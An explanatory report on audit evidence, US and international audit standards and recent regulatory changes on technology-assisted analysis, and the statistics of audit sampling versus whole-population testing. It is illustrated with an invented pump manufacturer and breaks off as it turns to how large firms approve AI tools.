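# Audit standards and human review of AI-processed evidence

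## How an audit gathers evidence, who writes the rules, and where AI comes in

In a financial statement audit, an independent accounting firm examines a company's accounts and gives its opinion on whether they present the company's finances fairly. The company's managers prepare the accounts, and their bonuses or the terms of the company's next loan may depend on the figures. Shareholders and lenders cannot go through the books themselves, so they rely on the auditor. The audit gives them what the profession calls reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence that the accounts contain no large errors.

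Harwick Pumps is an invented company that makes industrial pumps. Its shares are listed in New York, and it owns a British subsidiary with separate accounts. In a year, Harwick issues about 80,000 sales invoices under about 1,200 customer contracts, and records revenue of $400 million and a profit before tax of $40 million. On 30 December it records a $3 million sale to a water utility, but the pumps don't leave the warehouse until 4 January. If the contract transfers the pumps to the customer on dispatch, the revenue belongs to the following year, and this year's accounts contain a misstatement, which is an amount or disclosure that is wrong because of error or fraud. A clerk may have typed the wrong date, or a sales director may have wanted to reach a target. The figure is equally wrong in both cases, but a director who moved one sale may have moved others and may have altered the paperwork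 to match.

Rather than look for every error, auditors set a level of materiality, the size above which a misstatement could influence the decisions of people who use the accounts. The standards give no formula, but a common starting point is 5% of profit before tax. For Harwick that would be $2 million, so the water utility sale is material on its own. A smaller error can still matter if, for instance, it turns a loss into a profit. Small errors also add up. Forty invoices each overstated by $60,000 come to $2.4 million, so the auditor keeps a running list of errors and leaves out only the clearly trivial ones. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), is considering guidance on where to draw that line, according to its agenda page, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*. That line matters more when a tool checks all 80,000 invoices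 and finds hundreds of small differences.

Auditors base their opinion on audit evidence, which is all the information behind their conclusions, including invoices, contracts, letters from banks, their own stock counts and managers' explanations. This evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. The riskier the item, the more evidence the auditor needs. Appropriate evidence is both relevant and reliable. It is relevant if it bears on the point in question. Harwick's contract with the utility, for example, is evidence of the price but not of the day the pumps left. Evidence is reliable if the auditor can trust its source and how it arrived, so a delivery record that the haulage company sends directly to the auditor is more reliable than a copy from Harwick's sales office.

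More evidence does not make up for bad evidence. This principle is much older than AI, but it applies directly to audits that use it. Once Harwick's invoices are in a tool, testing all 80,000 takes little more work than testing 800. But if the dispatch dates in the file are wrong, the tool compares all 80,000 invoices with wrong dates, and the results are worth very little as evidence.

### Controls, details and patterns

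The auditor first judges where the accounts could be materially wrong. At Harwick, sales recorded close to the year end would be one of the main risks. The auditor then chooses among tests of controls, tests of details and analytical procedures.

A test of controls examines the company's safeguards. Harwick's system should block an invoice until the warehouse has entered a dispatch record. The auditor might try to issue a dummy invoice without one, find out who can override the block, and see whether anyone did so in December. If the control worked all year, the auditor can check fewer individual sales.

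A test of details checks the individual items that make up an account, including details such as the date, amount or terms of a sale. The auditor compares the utility's invoice with the contract, the haulier's delivery record and the eventual payment. In an analytical procedure, the auditor works out what a figure should be and compares the result with the accounts. If Harwick shipped 190,000 pumps at an average price of $2,000, revenue should be about $380 million, but the accounts show $400 million. The $20 million gap is ten times materiality, so the auditor needs an explanation and evidence to support it.

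It matters which of these an auditor has performed, because under PCAOB standards an analytical procedure alone is not enough for the most serious risks; the auditor has to test details as well. The two are harder to tell apart when software does some of both, as when a tool matches every invoice with its dispatch record and also charts monthly sales against shipments. In 2024 the PCAOB revised its description of a test of details with such tools in mind. The audit firm KPMG objected that the new wording would affect auditors' ability to decide consistently which procedures qualify. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has to approve PCAOB standards, thought that KPMG had misunderstood. In its approval order, *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Granting Approval of Amendments* (2024), the SEC endorsed leaving the auditor to decide, audit by audit, how finely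 to break an account down, so classifying a procedure still requires judgement, which others may later question.

### Who writes the rules, and which of them bind

Because Harwick's shares trade in New York, its audit comes under the PCAOB. Congress created this nonprofit corporation in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after Enron collapsed, to oversee audits of companies subject to US securities law. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) restates that purpose. The board sets audit standards, inspects firms and their work, and can take enforcement action, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget and standards.

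The 2024 amendments show how a standard comes into force. They cover technology-assisted analysis, the PCAOB's term for analyzing electronic information with software tools during an audit. The board adopted them on 12 June and filed them with the SEC eight days later. The SEC published them for comment in July and received six letters, five from large audit firms and one from the Center for Audit Quality, the profession's association. All six asked for guidance on how to apply the new text. Most feared that one paragraph, on information that a company receives from outsiders and passes to its auditor, would require auditors to test every such item regardless of risk. PwC would not support the amendments "without further amendment or contemporaneous interpretive guidance". The SEC approved them unchanged on 20 August. It read the paragraph as allowing auditors to test according to risk and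 encouraged the PCAOB to issue guidance on the point.

That exchange illustrates the difference between a standard and guidance. A standard binds the auditor, and the regulator can punish a firm that breaks it. In guidance, the regulator or its staff explain how they understand a standard. Guidance can settle an argument about what a standard means, but it cannot add a requirement. After an audit is over, the regulator's staff may inspect it by opening selected files and judging the work against the standards. Inspectors don't make rules either, but firms plan their audits with inspectors in mind. The SEC noted that the PCAOB expected the amendments to benefit audits where auditors had held back from using technology-assisted analysis because of the risk of noncompliance. Uncertainty about a rule can evidently stop auditors from using a tool that no rule forbids.

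The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, maintains separate standards for audits of private companies in the United States. The PCAOB adopted AICPA standards as a stopgap in April 2003, and some of them remain in force.

Most other countries start from the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues. The board belongs to the International Foundation for Ethics and Audit, and a separate Public Interest Oversight Board supervises it (IAASB, 2026). The IAASB cannot discipline auditors, and an ISA is binding only in countries that have adopted it. In the United Kingdom, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) issues its own edition with additions, the ISAs (UK), and inspects the audits of the largest companies. Auditors of Harwick's British subsidiary would follow that edition, quite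 possibly using the same software that the American team uses on the parent.

### Four kinds of automated review

*AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that an AICPA practice aid from October 2026 discusses how AI differs from standard automation, since the difference may change an auditor's assessment of risk. AI tools also differ greatly from one another, and a person checking their work has a different job with each, so it helps to separate four kinds of review.

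Rule-based matching is the oldest method and needs no AI. The auditor writes a condition, for example that every invoice must have a dispatch record with the same quantity and a date no later than the invoice's. The software applies it to all 80,000 invoices and lists those that fail. Anyone can apply the condition to a listed invoice by hand and get the same answer. If the result is wrong, the fault is in the data or the condition, and a careful person can find it.

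In anomaly scoring, a statistical or machine-learning model scores each transaction by how unusual it is compared with the rest. A $900,000 sale entered at 11 p.m. on a Sunday by someone who rarely enters sales would score high. The auditor picks a cut-off and investigates the transactions that score above it. Many high-scoring transactions turn out to be correct, and a fraud built to resemble ordinary sales may score low. A score can also be hard to explain because it may depend on dozens of features at once.

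Auditors use language models to review documents. An auditor might ask one to list every clause in Harwick's 1,200 contracts that lets a customer return the pumps, because a right of return can change how much revenue Harwick may record. The model answers in sentences that read just as smoothly when they are wrong. If it lists a clause that isn't in the contract it cites, a reviewer can find the error by opening that contract. A clause the model missed is harder to catch because nothing in the output points to it.

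An agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out several steps towards a goal. It could choose the December sales to test, fetch the contracts and delivery records, compare them, follow up on a missing document and draft a conclusion for the working papers (the audit file). A mistake at one step can affect the later ones. If the agent fetches the wrong version of the utility's contract, it may compare the documents correctly and draw a conclusion that follows from them, yet still be wrong about the sale. A reviewer who sees only the draft conclusion is unlikely to notice, so the firm has to decide which steps a person reviews and what that person sees.

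These distinctions are practical ones. The PCAOB's term "technology-assisted analysis" is broad enough to cover all four kinds, and the IAASB has deliberately chosen principles over rules for particular technologies. That choice is sensible because a rule about a particular type of model could be out of date before it took effect. But the standards therefore leave some concrete questions to the firms. For example, no PCAOB standard or ISA specifies how many of a model's contract summaries a person must compare with the contracts.

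Some audits use these tools more than others. In the assessment the SEC relied on, technology-assisted analysis appeared less common among US firms outside the six global networks (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Grant Thornton, KPMG and PwC) than among those inside them. Companies legally classed as "emerging growth", which are mostly newer to the stock market, are about 2.6 times as likely as other listed companies to have an auditor from outside the networks.

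### The PCAOB's change of course in 2026

The board responsible for the American rules on AI is almost entirely new. *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift* (Ho, 2026) reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, pushed out the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, in July 2025, and that on 30 January 2026 the SEC named a successor and three other new members, keeping only George Botic, the acting chair. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent 40 years at EY, according to the PCAOB (2026). *PCAOB chief auditor Barbara Vanich to depart* (Hagy, 2026) reports that Vanich, whose office develops the standards, was to leave in July after 17 years at the PCAOB.

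The board's new leaders dropped nearly all of the rule-writing projects they had inherited. The only 2025 project left on the interim agenda of 5 May was one to monitor technology in auditing (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects*, 2026). The board was also asking the public what it should do, and dozens of respondents put AI and private equity's purchases of accounting firms at or near the top of their priorities (Bloomberg Law, *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*, 2026). In June the board consulted for the first time on its standard-setting agenda itself, and described data and technology, including AI, as a "critical emerging issue" (Ho, *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*, 2026).

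*PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* (Hagy, 2026) dates the resulting agenda to about 1 October. None of the five standard-setting projects now on the PCAOB page is about AI, though the projects on fraud and on going concern (whether a company can stay in business) may also address technology. Data and technology is a research project, which could lead to a new standard, to guidance or only to more research.

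The most direct response to the letters is a plan for two-part staff guidance, covering what a company's use of "super intelligence" in its financial reporting means for the audit and how auditors use it themselves. Superintelligence usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, which is not what Harwick's auditors are using when they run contracts through a language model. According to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, President Trump ordered federal departments and agencies on 29 September 2026 to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies still write AI. The PCAOB's page uses "super intelligence" for the planned guidance and "generative artificial intelligence"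 in an account of earlier research. There is no sign that the new label widens or narrows the subject.

The page gives no date for this guidance, and it describes the staff as planning it in one place and only considering it in another, so firms would be unwise to build a timetable around it. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Christina Ho, then a member of the board, said firms needed clear guidance on using AI responsibly, covering model validation, documentation and quality control. Logothetis has also planned a formal channel for firms to consult the chief auditor's office on novel questions, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB requests public comment on strategic priorities in first open meeting*. A firm with an unusual tool might get an answer that way sooner than it would from general guidance.

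### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The PCAOB's other large change is QC 1000, a standard on how a firm controls the quality of all its audits, and so how it manages the tools its auditors use. Its history shows that an approved effective date can change. In September 2024 the SEC approved the standard to take effect on 15 December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), but in August 2025 the PCAOB postponed it by a year (PCAOB, 2025). The PCAOB's new board amended the standard in September 2026, partly to cut the cost of compliance, but kept the date of 15 December 2026 (PCAOB, 2026). The SEC approved those amendments on 2 November, six weeks before the standard was to take effect.

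The IAASB is rewriting more of its standards, and more slowly. Its exposure drafts, which are proposals for public comment, cover the three ISAs at the centre of evidence-gathering, ISA 330 on responding to risks, ISA 500 on audit evidence and ISA 520 on analytical procedures, and include a new definition of audit evidence for a digital environment. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final texts for the last quarter of 2027. The IAASB normally gives firms well over a year to prepare, so the present ISAs will probably govern audits into 2029. Meanwhile, the IAASB is publishing guides on how its existing quality standards apply to AI tools, with a timetable in its *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*. The FRC also issued its first guidance on AI in audit in June 2025 and added to it in 2026.

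| Body | Document | Force | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC and PCAOB | Amendments on technology-assisted analysis (AS 1105, AS 2301, AS 2501) | Binding | Audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 |
| PCAOB | QC 1000, on a firm's quality control | Binding from its effective date | 15 December 2026 |
| PCAOB | Staff guidance on "super intelligence" | Planned; will not bind | No date |
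| AICPA, in Bacudo | Practice aid on AI in audits | Guidance | October 2026 |
| IAASB | Exposure drafts of ISA 330, ISA 500 and ISA 520 | Proposal | Comments due 15 December 2026; final standards targeted for the fourth quarter of 2027 |
| IAASB | Revisions of ISA 501 and ISA 505, on matters such as inventory and outside confirmations | In preparation | Final standards targeted for the first quarter of 2028 |
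| IAASB | Guides on AI-enabled tools | Guidance | Introduction and Guide 1 available; Guide 2 in January or February 2027, Guide 3 in April or May, full set with Guide 4 in July or August |
| FRC | Guidance on AI in audit | Guidance | June 2025, with additions in 2026 |

Harwick's financial year runs from January to December, so its 2026 audit is the first under the PCAOB's amendments. QC 1000 takes effect about two weeks before the year end, so the audit firm should have its new quality system running by the time its staff test the December sales. The team in Britain will examine the subsidiary's sales under the existing ISAs (UK), alongside the FRC's guidance.

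## Choosing between a sample and the whole population

Once Harwick's auditors know where the accounts could be wrong, they have to decide which items to examine. For most of the past century, auditors of large companies tested a sample because examining everything cost too much. Software has made some checks cheap enough to run on every item, but others, such as writing to a customer and waiting for a reply, cost about as much as they always did.

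### From checking every entry to statistical sampling

Before the twentieth century, many audits covered every transaction, according to the AICPA guide *Audit sampling* (1983). American companies then grew too large for this, and auditors began to test selected items instead, with little guidance. In 1917 the *Federal Reserve Bulletin* printed a programme of audit procedures that had the auditor select "a few book items" of inventory. In 1955 the accountants' institute published several accountants' plans for the same case-study audit and found "no clear-cut pattern" in how much each would test.

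By then some auditors were borrowing methods from statistics, while others doubted that these belonged in auditing. The methods were attractive because auditors need reliable information at low cost, as the National Academies' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* explains, and a well-chosen sample can supply it. A committee of the institute concluded in 1962 that auditing standards permitted statistical sampling. In 1981 the AICPA issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 39 (SAS 39), which covers both statistical samples and samples that auditors design by judgement.

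Much of its wording survives in the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, which binds Harwick's auditor. The team in Britain follows the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025). Neither standard prescribes a sample size, so the firm has to work out how many items to test to reduce sampling risk, the risk that the items tested are not representative of the rest, to an acceptable level.

### Everything, specific items or a sample

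An auditor can test every item in an account, specific items, or a sample meant to represent the rest. The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) describes these as alternatives, but most audits combine them.

Harwick's auditor might select every sale above $1 million, or every sale that the sales director entered personally. The results apply only to those items, so finding 20 large invoices correct gives the auditor no basis for a conclusion about the other 79,980. A sample supports a conclusion about the whole population, provided that every item had a chance of being selected.

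In an example from the AICPA guide, a company has bought $2 million of fixed assets, $1.6 million of it in five purchases and the remaining $400,000 in 400 small ones. The auditor examines the five large purchases. Whether the auditor also needs to sample the other 400 depends on the risk that they contain a material error. A high coverage figure, such as the 80% of the money examined here, doesn't settle that question.

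The auditor also has to select from the right list. No selection from Harwick's recorded sales, however large, can reveal a sale that Harwick failed to record. To find one, the auditor has to start from the shipping documents and look for the matching invoices.

### A worked example in dollars

Receivables, the money that customers owe, usually consist of a few very large amounts and many small ones. If the auditor picked invoices at random, most of the sample would be small invoices and much of the money would go unexamined. In monetary-unit sampling, the auditor instead selects individual dollars and examines the invoice that contains each one. A $20,000 invoice is therefore ten times as likely to be selected as a $2,000 one.

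The auditor has already tested the $3 million sale to the water utility separately, and Harwick has corrected it. That leaves $50 million of receivables. The auditor sets a tolerable misstatement of $1 million for this account, which is the largest error it could contain without making the financial statements as a whole materially wrong. This is lower than the overall materiality of $2 million because other accounts may contain errors too.

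If $1 million of the $50 million were fictitious, each dollar selected would have a 98% chance of being genuine. The chance that 150 selected dollars would all be genuine is 0.98^150, or a little under 5%. So if the auditor draws 150 dollars and finds nothing wrong, either the overstatement is below $1 million or something with less than a 5% chance has happened.

In practice auditors use a table of reliability factors. For a 5% risk of accepting an account that is materially wrong, the factor is 3.0. The auditor divides the tolerable misstatement by the factor to get the sampling interval, and divides the account by the interval to get the sample size. The AICPA factors give these results for Harwick:

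| Risk of accepting a $1 million overstatement | Factor | Interval | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 1 | $1,000,000 | 50 |
| 14% | 2 | $500,000 | 100 |
| 5% | 3 | $333,333 | 150 |

At the 5% level, the auditor picks a random starting point within the first $333,333, say the 120,000th dollar, and takes every 333,333rd dollar after it. Any invoice at least as large as the interval is certain to be selected. If a very large invoice is selected twice, the auditor counts it once, so the number of invoices examined can be slightly below 150.

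Suppose that one of these invoices was recorded at $10,000 but should have been $6,000, and that the rest are correct. The $4,000 error is 40% of the invoice, and the invoice represents an interval of $333,333. The auditor therefore projects an error of 40% of $333,333, or about $133,000. This is the best estimate of the overstatement in the whole account.

The auditor then allows for the possibility that the sample understates the error by chance. With no errors at all, the upper limit on the overstatement would have been $1 million, which is 3.0 times the interval. With one error the factor rises to about 4.75, which comes from the Poisson distribution, the standard description of how often rare events occur. Multiplying the projected error by the extra 1.75 adds about $233,000. The upper limit is now about $1.23 million, above the tolerable $1 million, so the test fails.

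After a failed test, the auditor can no longer say with 95% confidence that receivables are overstated by less than $1 million. The test doesn't show that the overstatement is more than $1 million, and the best estimate is still $133,000. HighBond's software manual *Evaluating errors in a monetary unit sample* says users should conclude from such a result that the amounts "are materially misstated", but the calculation doesn't support that conclusion. The AICPA guide warns that this method may overstate the allowance for sampling risk when the sample contains errors, and so may lead auditors to reject a sound account.

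Under the FRC's standard, Harwick's auditor could now ask the company to investigate and correct its receivables, or do more testing. The original plan assumed no errors, so one substantial error was enough to make the account fail. A larger sample at the outset would have left some room for error. If the auditor had expected about $200,000 of overstatement, they would have set aside 1.6 times that amount under the AICPA method, leaving $680,000 to divide by 3.0. The interval would have been about $227,000 and the sample 221 invoices, 71 more than in the original plan. The same 40% error would then have produced an upper limit of about $839,000, and the account would have passed.

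### What a clean sample can show

A simpler rule covers tests with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether somebody approved an invoice. If 5% of all approvals were missing, the chance of finding none missing among 59 randomly chosen invoices would be just under 5%. So an auditor who finds no errors in 59 items can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. To conclude that it is below 1%, the auditor needs 299 items without an error. In both cases, the rate is roughly three divided by the number of items. The size of the population hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a sample of 59 works about as well for 80,000 invoices as for 8 million.

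In audit sampling, 95% confidence means that if a balance were materially wrong, there would be at most a 5% chance of drawing a sample with as few errors as the auditor found. The FRC's *Audit sampling* (2023), a review of practice at seven large firms, simplifies this to a 95% probability that the balance is not materially wrong. That probability also depends on what else the auditor knows about the company.

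Even a good sample can miss large errors. If one per cent of Harwick's 80,000 invoices were wrong, those 800 invoices would total $4 million at the average value of $5,000, which is twice materiality. Rare problems are even harder to find. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten false invoices among the 80,000, the auditor would have to draw about 20,700 at random, or roughly a quarter. Weighting the selection by value helps only when the false invoices are large.

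### How auditors sample in practice

The formula is less objective than it looks because the auditor supplies the inputs. The FRC's reviewers gave the seven firms' calculators the same £31.5 million account, with a tolerable error of £1.2 million, a high risk of misstatement and no evidence from other tests. The calculators gave similar sample sizes, between 71 and 79 items. The method used for Harwick, with a factor of 3.0, gives 79.

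Auditors usually have other evidence before they sample. Most firms let a team reduce the sample if it has already tested controls or performed an analytical procedure, and many assign that evidence a confidence percentage. The review found that, across the seven firms, analytical procedures could count for 40% to 60% confidence and data analytics for 20% to 60%. In its illustration, a high-risk balance needs 90% confidence, and the auditor gets 60% from controls and the remaining 30% from tests of details.

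Adding percentages like this is a rough method. A controls test with 60% confidence has a 40% chance of missing a material error, and a test of details with 30% confidence has a 70% chance. If the two fail independently, both miss the error 28% of the time, so the combined confidence is 72%. To reach 90%, the test of details would have to provide 75% confidence, which for Harwick's receivables means testing about 70 invoices instead of 18. The review acknowledges that such percentages are hard to apply to tests with no statistical basis, and says that some firms leave the judgement to the auditor without using a number.

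The FRC reviewed the working papers of eight audits under inspection, along with earlier inspection findings, and found that teams usually didn't explain why they believed other tests had provided the assurance they claimed. Several teams had overestimated that assurance and tested too few items to reach a conclusion, while a few had underestimated it and tested more than they needed. The sample-size calculators worked, but teams could get almost any sample size by changing an input they didn't have to explain.

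*Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) found similar latitude in a survey of sampling specialists at the head offices of the Big 4 and two other international firms. The firms required between 30% and about 95% confidence from a test of details, depending on the risk and on other evidence. Most samples contained between 10 and 100 items. Two of the six firms often planned for no errors, as Harwick's auditor did, while another allowed for errors of 20% of the tolerable amount.

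Those sample sizes help explain the appeal of testing everything. If Harwick's auditor applied the $333,333 interval to the full $400 million of revenue, the sample would be 1,200 invoices. Rather than test that many by hand, most teams would look for assurance elsewhere to reduce the sample.

#### Choosing without random numbers

Auditing standards allow haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without any system but tries to avoid bias. Five of the six firms in the survey permitted it for tests of controls, and only one of those required a larger sample to compensate. Hall, Herron and colleagues tested that remedy in *The effectiveness of increasing sample size to mitigate the influence of population* by having 142 participants choose haphazard samples from two populations. In a summary for practitioners, Hall and colleagues recommended random selection for critical work and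 urged standard-setters to reconsider when to accept haphazard selection. Their advice makes sense, because an auditor who tends to pick invoices at the top of the page will keep doing so in a sample twice the size.

Haphazard selection made more sense when a company's records were on paper. A spreadsheet can now pick random items in seconds. The FRC still found several audits in which the team had chosen items haphazardly but recorded the selection as random. All seven firms agreed to consider making random selection their stated preference.

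#### Errors that auditors explain away

There is more room for error after the test, when the auditor has to decide what a mistake implies. If Harwick's sales office says that a trainee typed the wrong price on the $10,000 invoice that should have been $6,000, the auditor may be tempted to treat the mistake as a one-off. The auditor would then count only the known error of $4,000 and pass receivables, which would fail if the auditor projected the error across the whole population.

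Most mistakes have a particular cause, so explaining an error doesn't show that it is unique. The invoices outside the sample can contain other mistakes with their own causes. The FRC's standard therefore lets an auditor call an error an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", after further work has shown with a high degree of certainty that the error does not affect the rest of the population. The definition in IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022) likewise requires the error to be "demonstrably not representative". The auditor still has to count an anomaly as an error unless the company corrects it.

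Auditors have often been more lenient than this. Elder and Allen (1998), in *An empirical investigation of the auditor's decision to project errors*, examined inventory and receivables errors in the files of three large firms and found that auditors often failed to project them. The auditors' most common written reason was that the error was immaterial. But a $4,000 error in a sample may represent $133,000 in the account, so auditors need to project an error before they can judge it immaterial. They also tended to treat larger errors as isolated, which left out of the calculation the errors that would change the result.

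Training and the firm's procedures may help. *The Effects of Audit Structure and Experience on Auditors' Decisions* (1997) reports an experiment in which 141 auditors from five of the then Big 6 firms said whether they would project or isolate each of six errors. Auditors from firms with more structured methods, and those with more experience of the task, were more likely to project. The strength of the client's controls didn't affect their choices. The firms may also have differed in other ways, so the result doesn't prove that structure was the cause.

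By 2015 one firm in the survey by Christensen and colleagues prohibited its teams from isolating errors. At another, the respondent believed it happened less than half of the time, which is far from "extremely rare", and said that a team could do it without consulting anyone outside the audit. A third respondent thought that "most auditors cannot manually recalculate the projection". If so, many auditors presumably lack an intuitive understanding of why a small error can have a large effect.

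Durney, Elder and Glover (2014) provide the best evidence on the other side in *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling*. They examined 160 sampling applications at one large firm after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Compared with earlier studies, they found fewer and smaller errors in the accounts, larger samples, and auditors who evaluated errors better. They concluded that the older criticisms may not be a serious concern for most samples. Their data come from a single firm, but cover what auditors did rather than what head offices believed, which is what the 2015 survey recorded. The failures of the 1990s are not a sound measure of practice today.

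Hall, Hunton and Pierce's survey of sampling practices in public accounting, industry and government no longer counts as evidence for either side. The journal *Accounting Horizons* retracted it in September 2015, according to the bibliography at Management And Accounting Web. Three months earlier, the American Accounting Association had announced 25 retractions after an investigation of James Hunton for misconduct. According to Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015), the association cited the pattern of misconduct and the co-authors' inability to produce data or confirm that the studies had taken place as described.

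### What testing everything removes

Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor may accept some uncertainty after weighing the time and money needed to examine all the data against the harm a wrong conclusion could do. If those factors don't justify the uncertainty, the auditor must examine everything, which the standard describes as seldom necessary. The AICPA settled on that reasoning when people had to open every file to examine everything. If a tool can match 80,000 invoices with 80,000 dispatch records overnight, an auditor who matches only 150 of them needs another reason for sampling.

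Testing every invoice removes sampling risk for that test. The auditor doesn't need to project results from a sample, and an error that occurs once in 10,000 invoices turns up if the test can detect it. A full set of results can also show that the errors come from one warehouse or one customer, a pattern that might not appear in a sample of 150. According to the PCAOB's 2024 release, auditors used technology-assisted analysis mainly to find where the risks lie, though some had begun to use it to test the details of every item in a population.

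The firms in the FRC's review disagreed about how far whole-population testing would replace sampling. Some had begun to rely less on samples, most commonly for revenue, and one expected sampling to become a "last resort". Others said many of their clients couldn't supply good enough data for the tools, or reported trouble recruiting people with the skills to use them. Even the enthusiastic firms expected to keep using samples to test controls and to check the reliability of reports produced by the company. Checking these reports is particularly important for whole-population tests, which depend on them, so somebody has to compare at least some of the entries with the original records.

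People outside the profession may also come to expect more of audits. A shareholder who hears that the auditor tested every sale could easily assume that every sale was genuine. The IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) notes that more persuasive evidence from technology could raise expectations of what "reasonable assurance" means, though the board gives the issue a low priority for now.

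### What testing everything leaves in place

Non-sampling risk is the risk of a wrong conclusion for any reason other than an unrepresentative sample. The auditor may choose a test that can't detect the error, or may see an error and not recognise it. According to the PCAOB's standard, an auditor can apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a material misstatement. The AICPA's guide already included that sentence in 1983, long before anyone could match 80,000 invoices overnight.

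Suppose Harwick's sales director invents a customer and records 200 sales to it of $15,000 each, $3 million in all. An accomplice in the warehouse enters a dispatch record for every sale, with the right quantity and date. The auditor's tool compares all 80,000 invoices with the dispatch records and finds that these 200 match. The software and the arithmetic are correct, but the test misses the fraud because it compares two sets of the company's own records, and the director and the accomplice created the false entries in both.

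Suppose the auditor instead selects 150 dollars at random from the year's revenue and writes to the customer behind each one. The fictitious sales are 0.75% of revenue, so there is about a 68% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. For this fraud, the 150 letters are better evidence than the 80,000 matches because they give the auditor a chance of discovering it, even though the director may control the customer's address and send a convincing reply.

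A whole-population test can still be thorough, but its strength depends on what the auditor compares the invoices with. If the tool also matched every invoice with money received, using records that came directly from the bank, the auditor would be much harder to deceive, because the director would have to find $3 million in cash.

Software can also apply a wrong rule consistently. If some of Harwick's contracts transfer the pumps on arrival at the customer's site, a rule based on the dispatch date will wrongly pass every sale under those contracts in which the pumps left the warehouse in December and arrived in January. A person testing a sample might make the same mistake, but might also open one of the contracts and notice the delivery terms. An auditor can't detect either failure from the number of items tested.

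The auditor also can't calculate non-sampling risk. The AICPA guide says that no sampling method measures it. According to the guide, auditors can reduce it through planning, supervision and the proper running of the firm, but how to control it is beyond the guide's scope. The PCAOB's standard still holds that such measures can make non-sampling risk negligible. That may be true in a well-run audit, but neither text offers a way to tell whether it is true in a particular one. Testing everything therefore removes sampling risk, which auditors can measure, but still leaves non-sampling risk.

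### Which disciplines carry over

Apart from its statistical purpose, sampling restrained auditors. They set the number of items before examining any, selected the items using random numbers, and had a rule for what an error implied. Field evidence shows that auditors got around each of these restraints. But committing to a method makes evasion visible, because an inspector can see when a team wrote "random" but chose items haphazardly.

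Testing the whole population removes the decision about how many items to test, but a similar decision returns when a person has to review the results. If the tool lists 900 invoices that don't match, someone has to decide how many to investigate and how thoroughly, and the table of reliability factors doesn't give that number.

When an auditor tests the whole population, a condition in the software selects the items for review instead of random numbers, and the auditor can adjust that condition after seeing the results. Harwick's invoice to the water utility was dated five days before dispatch. A tool that lists every difference in dates would include it, perhaps with thousands of harmless ones. If the auditor shortens the list by allowing a five-day gap, the list will omit the $3 million error. There may be good reasons to allow a gap, but the auditor should choose it and record the reasons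 before seeing how many invoices it removes.

Sampling has a milder form of the same problem. Two of the firms surveyed by Christensen and colleagues let a team double its sample when a control fails, and rely on the control if no further failures turn up. A plan of 22 items has about a 10% chance of passing a control that fails one time in ten. Allowing a second sample of 22 after a single failure raises that chance to about 12%. The auditor can calculate this small increase, but nobody can calculate the risk when someone changes a tolerance after seeing the results.

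Projection is the sampling discipline that auditors can most safely drop when they test a whole population. If a test covers every invoice, a $4,000 error doesn't represent errors in untested invoices. The reasoning behind projection still has some use, because one error can point to others that the test can't detect. An auditor who learns that a flagged sale was fraudulent should reconsider the same salesperson's other sales, including those that matched.

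ISA 530 applies only when an auditor uses sampling, so an auditor who tests everything is exempt from other rules besides projection. These include its strict test for anomalies and its rule that an item the auditor cannot test by any suitable means counts as a misstatement. The rule on untestable items is still worth following when the whole population is tested. If 600 of Harwick's invoices have no dispatch date in the file, a tool might leave them out of the comparison and still report that everything it compared agreed. The PCAOB recognised a similar gap in 2024. Its standards covered how to evaluate a sample, but did not specify what to do about items identified in a test of specific items or of the whole population. Its amendments now set out considerations for investigating them.

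The analogy also has a more basic flaw. Sampling theory deals with uncertainty about the items nobody examined and assumes that the examined items were judged correctly. When a tool examines every item, the uncertainty is about whether its judgments are correct. A random sample can help if a person repeats the work on some of the items that passed. Finding no errors in 299 of them would support an error rate below 1%, but only if the person has better evidence than the tool had. A reviewer who compares the same invoices with the same dispatch records will pass the invented customer again. Even a reviewer who telephoned every customer in a random sample of 299 invoices would have only about a 53% chance of finding at least one of the 200 fictitious sales.

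## Approving an AI tool, and what the largest firms have put into use

An auditor who checks a few hundred of Harwick's invoices learns how a tool performed at Harwick, but little about how it performs elsewhere. Large audit firms try to find out how well a tool works more generally before they use it on any audit. A central team decides what the tool is for, tests it and writes the instructions, and the auditors at Harwick receive it as approved software. How much of its output they must check depends partly on how good the approval was.

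Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC audit most large listed companies. Suppose one of these firms audits Harwick and wants to use a language model to read Harwick's 1,200 customer contracts.

### From drafting memos to testing transactions

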